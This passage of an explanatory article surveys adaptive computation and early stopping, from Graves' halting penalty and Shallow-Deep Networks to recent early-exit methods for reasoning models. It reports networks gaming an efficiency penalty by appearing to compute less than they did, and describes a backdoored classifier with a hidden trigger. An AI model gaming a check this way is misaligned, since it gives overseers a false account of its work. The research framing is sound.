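N is the number of passes, τ is the penalty per pass, and R is 1 minus the sum of the halting values before the last pass. If the values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network stops after three passes, R is 0.3, and the total penalty is (3 + 0.3)τ, or 3.3τ. Gradient descent can adjust R because it changes smoothly, whereas N changes only in whole numbers. The final answer is a weighted average of the outputs of the three passes, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

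One task was to decide whether a list of up to 64 values contained an odd number of ones. Networks limited to a single pass were wrong almost 40% of the time, barely better than guessing. When networks could take extra passes, with a penalty (τ) of 0.03 or less for using them, the average error fell below 5%. Graves warned that behaviour depended heavily on τ, and *PonderNet* (2021), a paper on a later method, makes the same criticism.

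Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of passes, treating each halting value as the probability of stopping at that point. The networks learned to get around this penalty by setting the first halting value just below the threshold, keeping the next ones at zero, and stopping much later. With a first value of 0.98 and a value of 1 on the tenth pass, the expected number of passes is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or 1.18, but the network performs ten. The tenth pass gets a weight of only 0.02 in the final average, so the networks made its outputs very large to compensate.

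Here the efficiency penalty was itself the flawed checker. It rewarded networks for appearing to compute less, and training produced networks that appeared to do so but didn't. Gradient descent could have arrived at this through small changes that each lowered the loss, so it doesn't mean that the networks had a goal of avoiding the penalty.

### When later layers overturn a correct answer

Stopping early can also make answers more accurate. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added six small classifiers at different depths of image networks to get predictions before the final layer. In up to about half of a network's errors, at least one of these earlier classifiers had given the right answer.

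That figure overstates what early exiting can fix, because it counts cases where any of the six earlier predictions was right, and the network has no way to identify which one. Kaya and colleagues stopped the computation at the first prediction whose confidence passed a threshold. This cut average computation by more than half on two datasets and by more than a quarter on a third, while preserving accuracy.

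Another test used a network with a backdoor that made it misclassify images containing a hidden trigger. Adding early exits raised its accuracy on these images from 12% to 84%. The backdoor was still there, but the network now classified many of these images at an early exit, before the backdoor could take effect.

Kaya and colleagues added early exits in two ways. They either froze the original network and trained only the new classifiers, or trained everything together, which often improved the network's accuracy. Only joint training changes the features the original layers learn.

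### Stopping a reasoning model

The same distinction applies to reasoning models. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that interrupt a chain of thought, insert a marker that ends the thinking phase, and have the model answer from what it has written so far. Many of these methods leave the text before the interruption unchanged. They don't change the model's parameters, so they can't change its goals, although they can change what it does.

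*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes DEER, an early-exit method. When the model writes a word like "Wait", DEER has it produce a trial answer and ends the reasoning if the model is confident enough. The weakness is that reasoning models tend to be overconfident, especially when they are wrong.

Suppose such a method stops early on 80 problems, and the trial answer is right on 70 of them. If further reasoning would have corrected six of the ten wrong answers and spoiled two of the right ones, stopping early loses four correct answers overall. Whether early exiting raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on whether further reasoning would spoil more answers than it corrects.

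*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) argues that stopping when a model is confident can cut off its reasoning before it has finished correcting itself. Its method, PUMA, waits until new steps only repeat earlier conclusions. Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens on average without losing accuracy. However, the marker inserted to end reasoning may not always work, since *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) warns that models can continue reasoning after it.

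Other methods learn when to stop reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes a lightweight predictor that learns to recognise where a model's final answer first appears, which cut response time by more than half. The reasoning after that point can be judged unnecessary only in hindsight, because the predictor has to decide before the next check confirms or overturns the answer.

S-GRPO trains the reasoning model itself. According to *Don't Overthink It* (2025), the method inserts exit instructions at several points in one chain of thought and gives correct answers more reward the earlier they come. The training reward therefore favours efficiency directly and, like a length penalty, can favour a quick strategy over a more reliable one.

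A developer can test whether a stop-only method caused a failure by removing it. If an agent submits unchecked code with early exiting but checks its work when allowed to finish, it still has the habit of checking. If it skips the check even when allowed to finish, the cause lies in its parameters or its prompt. This test no longer works once a developer trains the model to stop at the same points by itself, as in one PUMA experiment, because the model has then learned to reason more briefly.
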